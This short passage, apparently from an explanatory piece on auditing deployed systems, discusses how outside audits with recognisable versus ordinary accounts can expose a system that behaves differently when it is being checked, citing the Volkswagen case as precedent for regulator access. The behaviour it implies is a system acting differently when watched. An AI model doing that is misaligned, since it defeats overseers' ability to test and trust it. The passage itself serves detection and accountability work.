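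Unlike hidden accounts and donations, inspection needs the company's consent or a legal order. An outside audit that finds a large, repeatable difference between recognisable and ordinary accounts can give a regulator a reason to demand access, much as the university researchers' findings did in the Volkswagen case.
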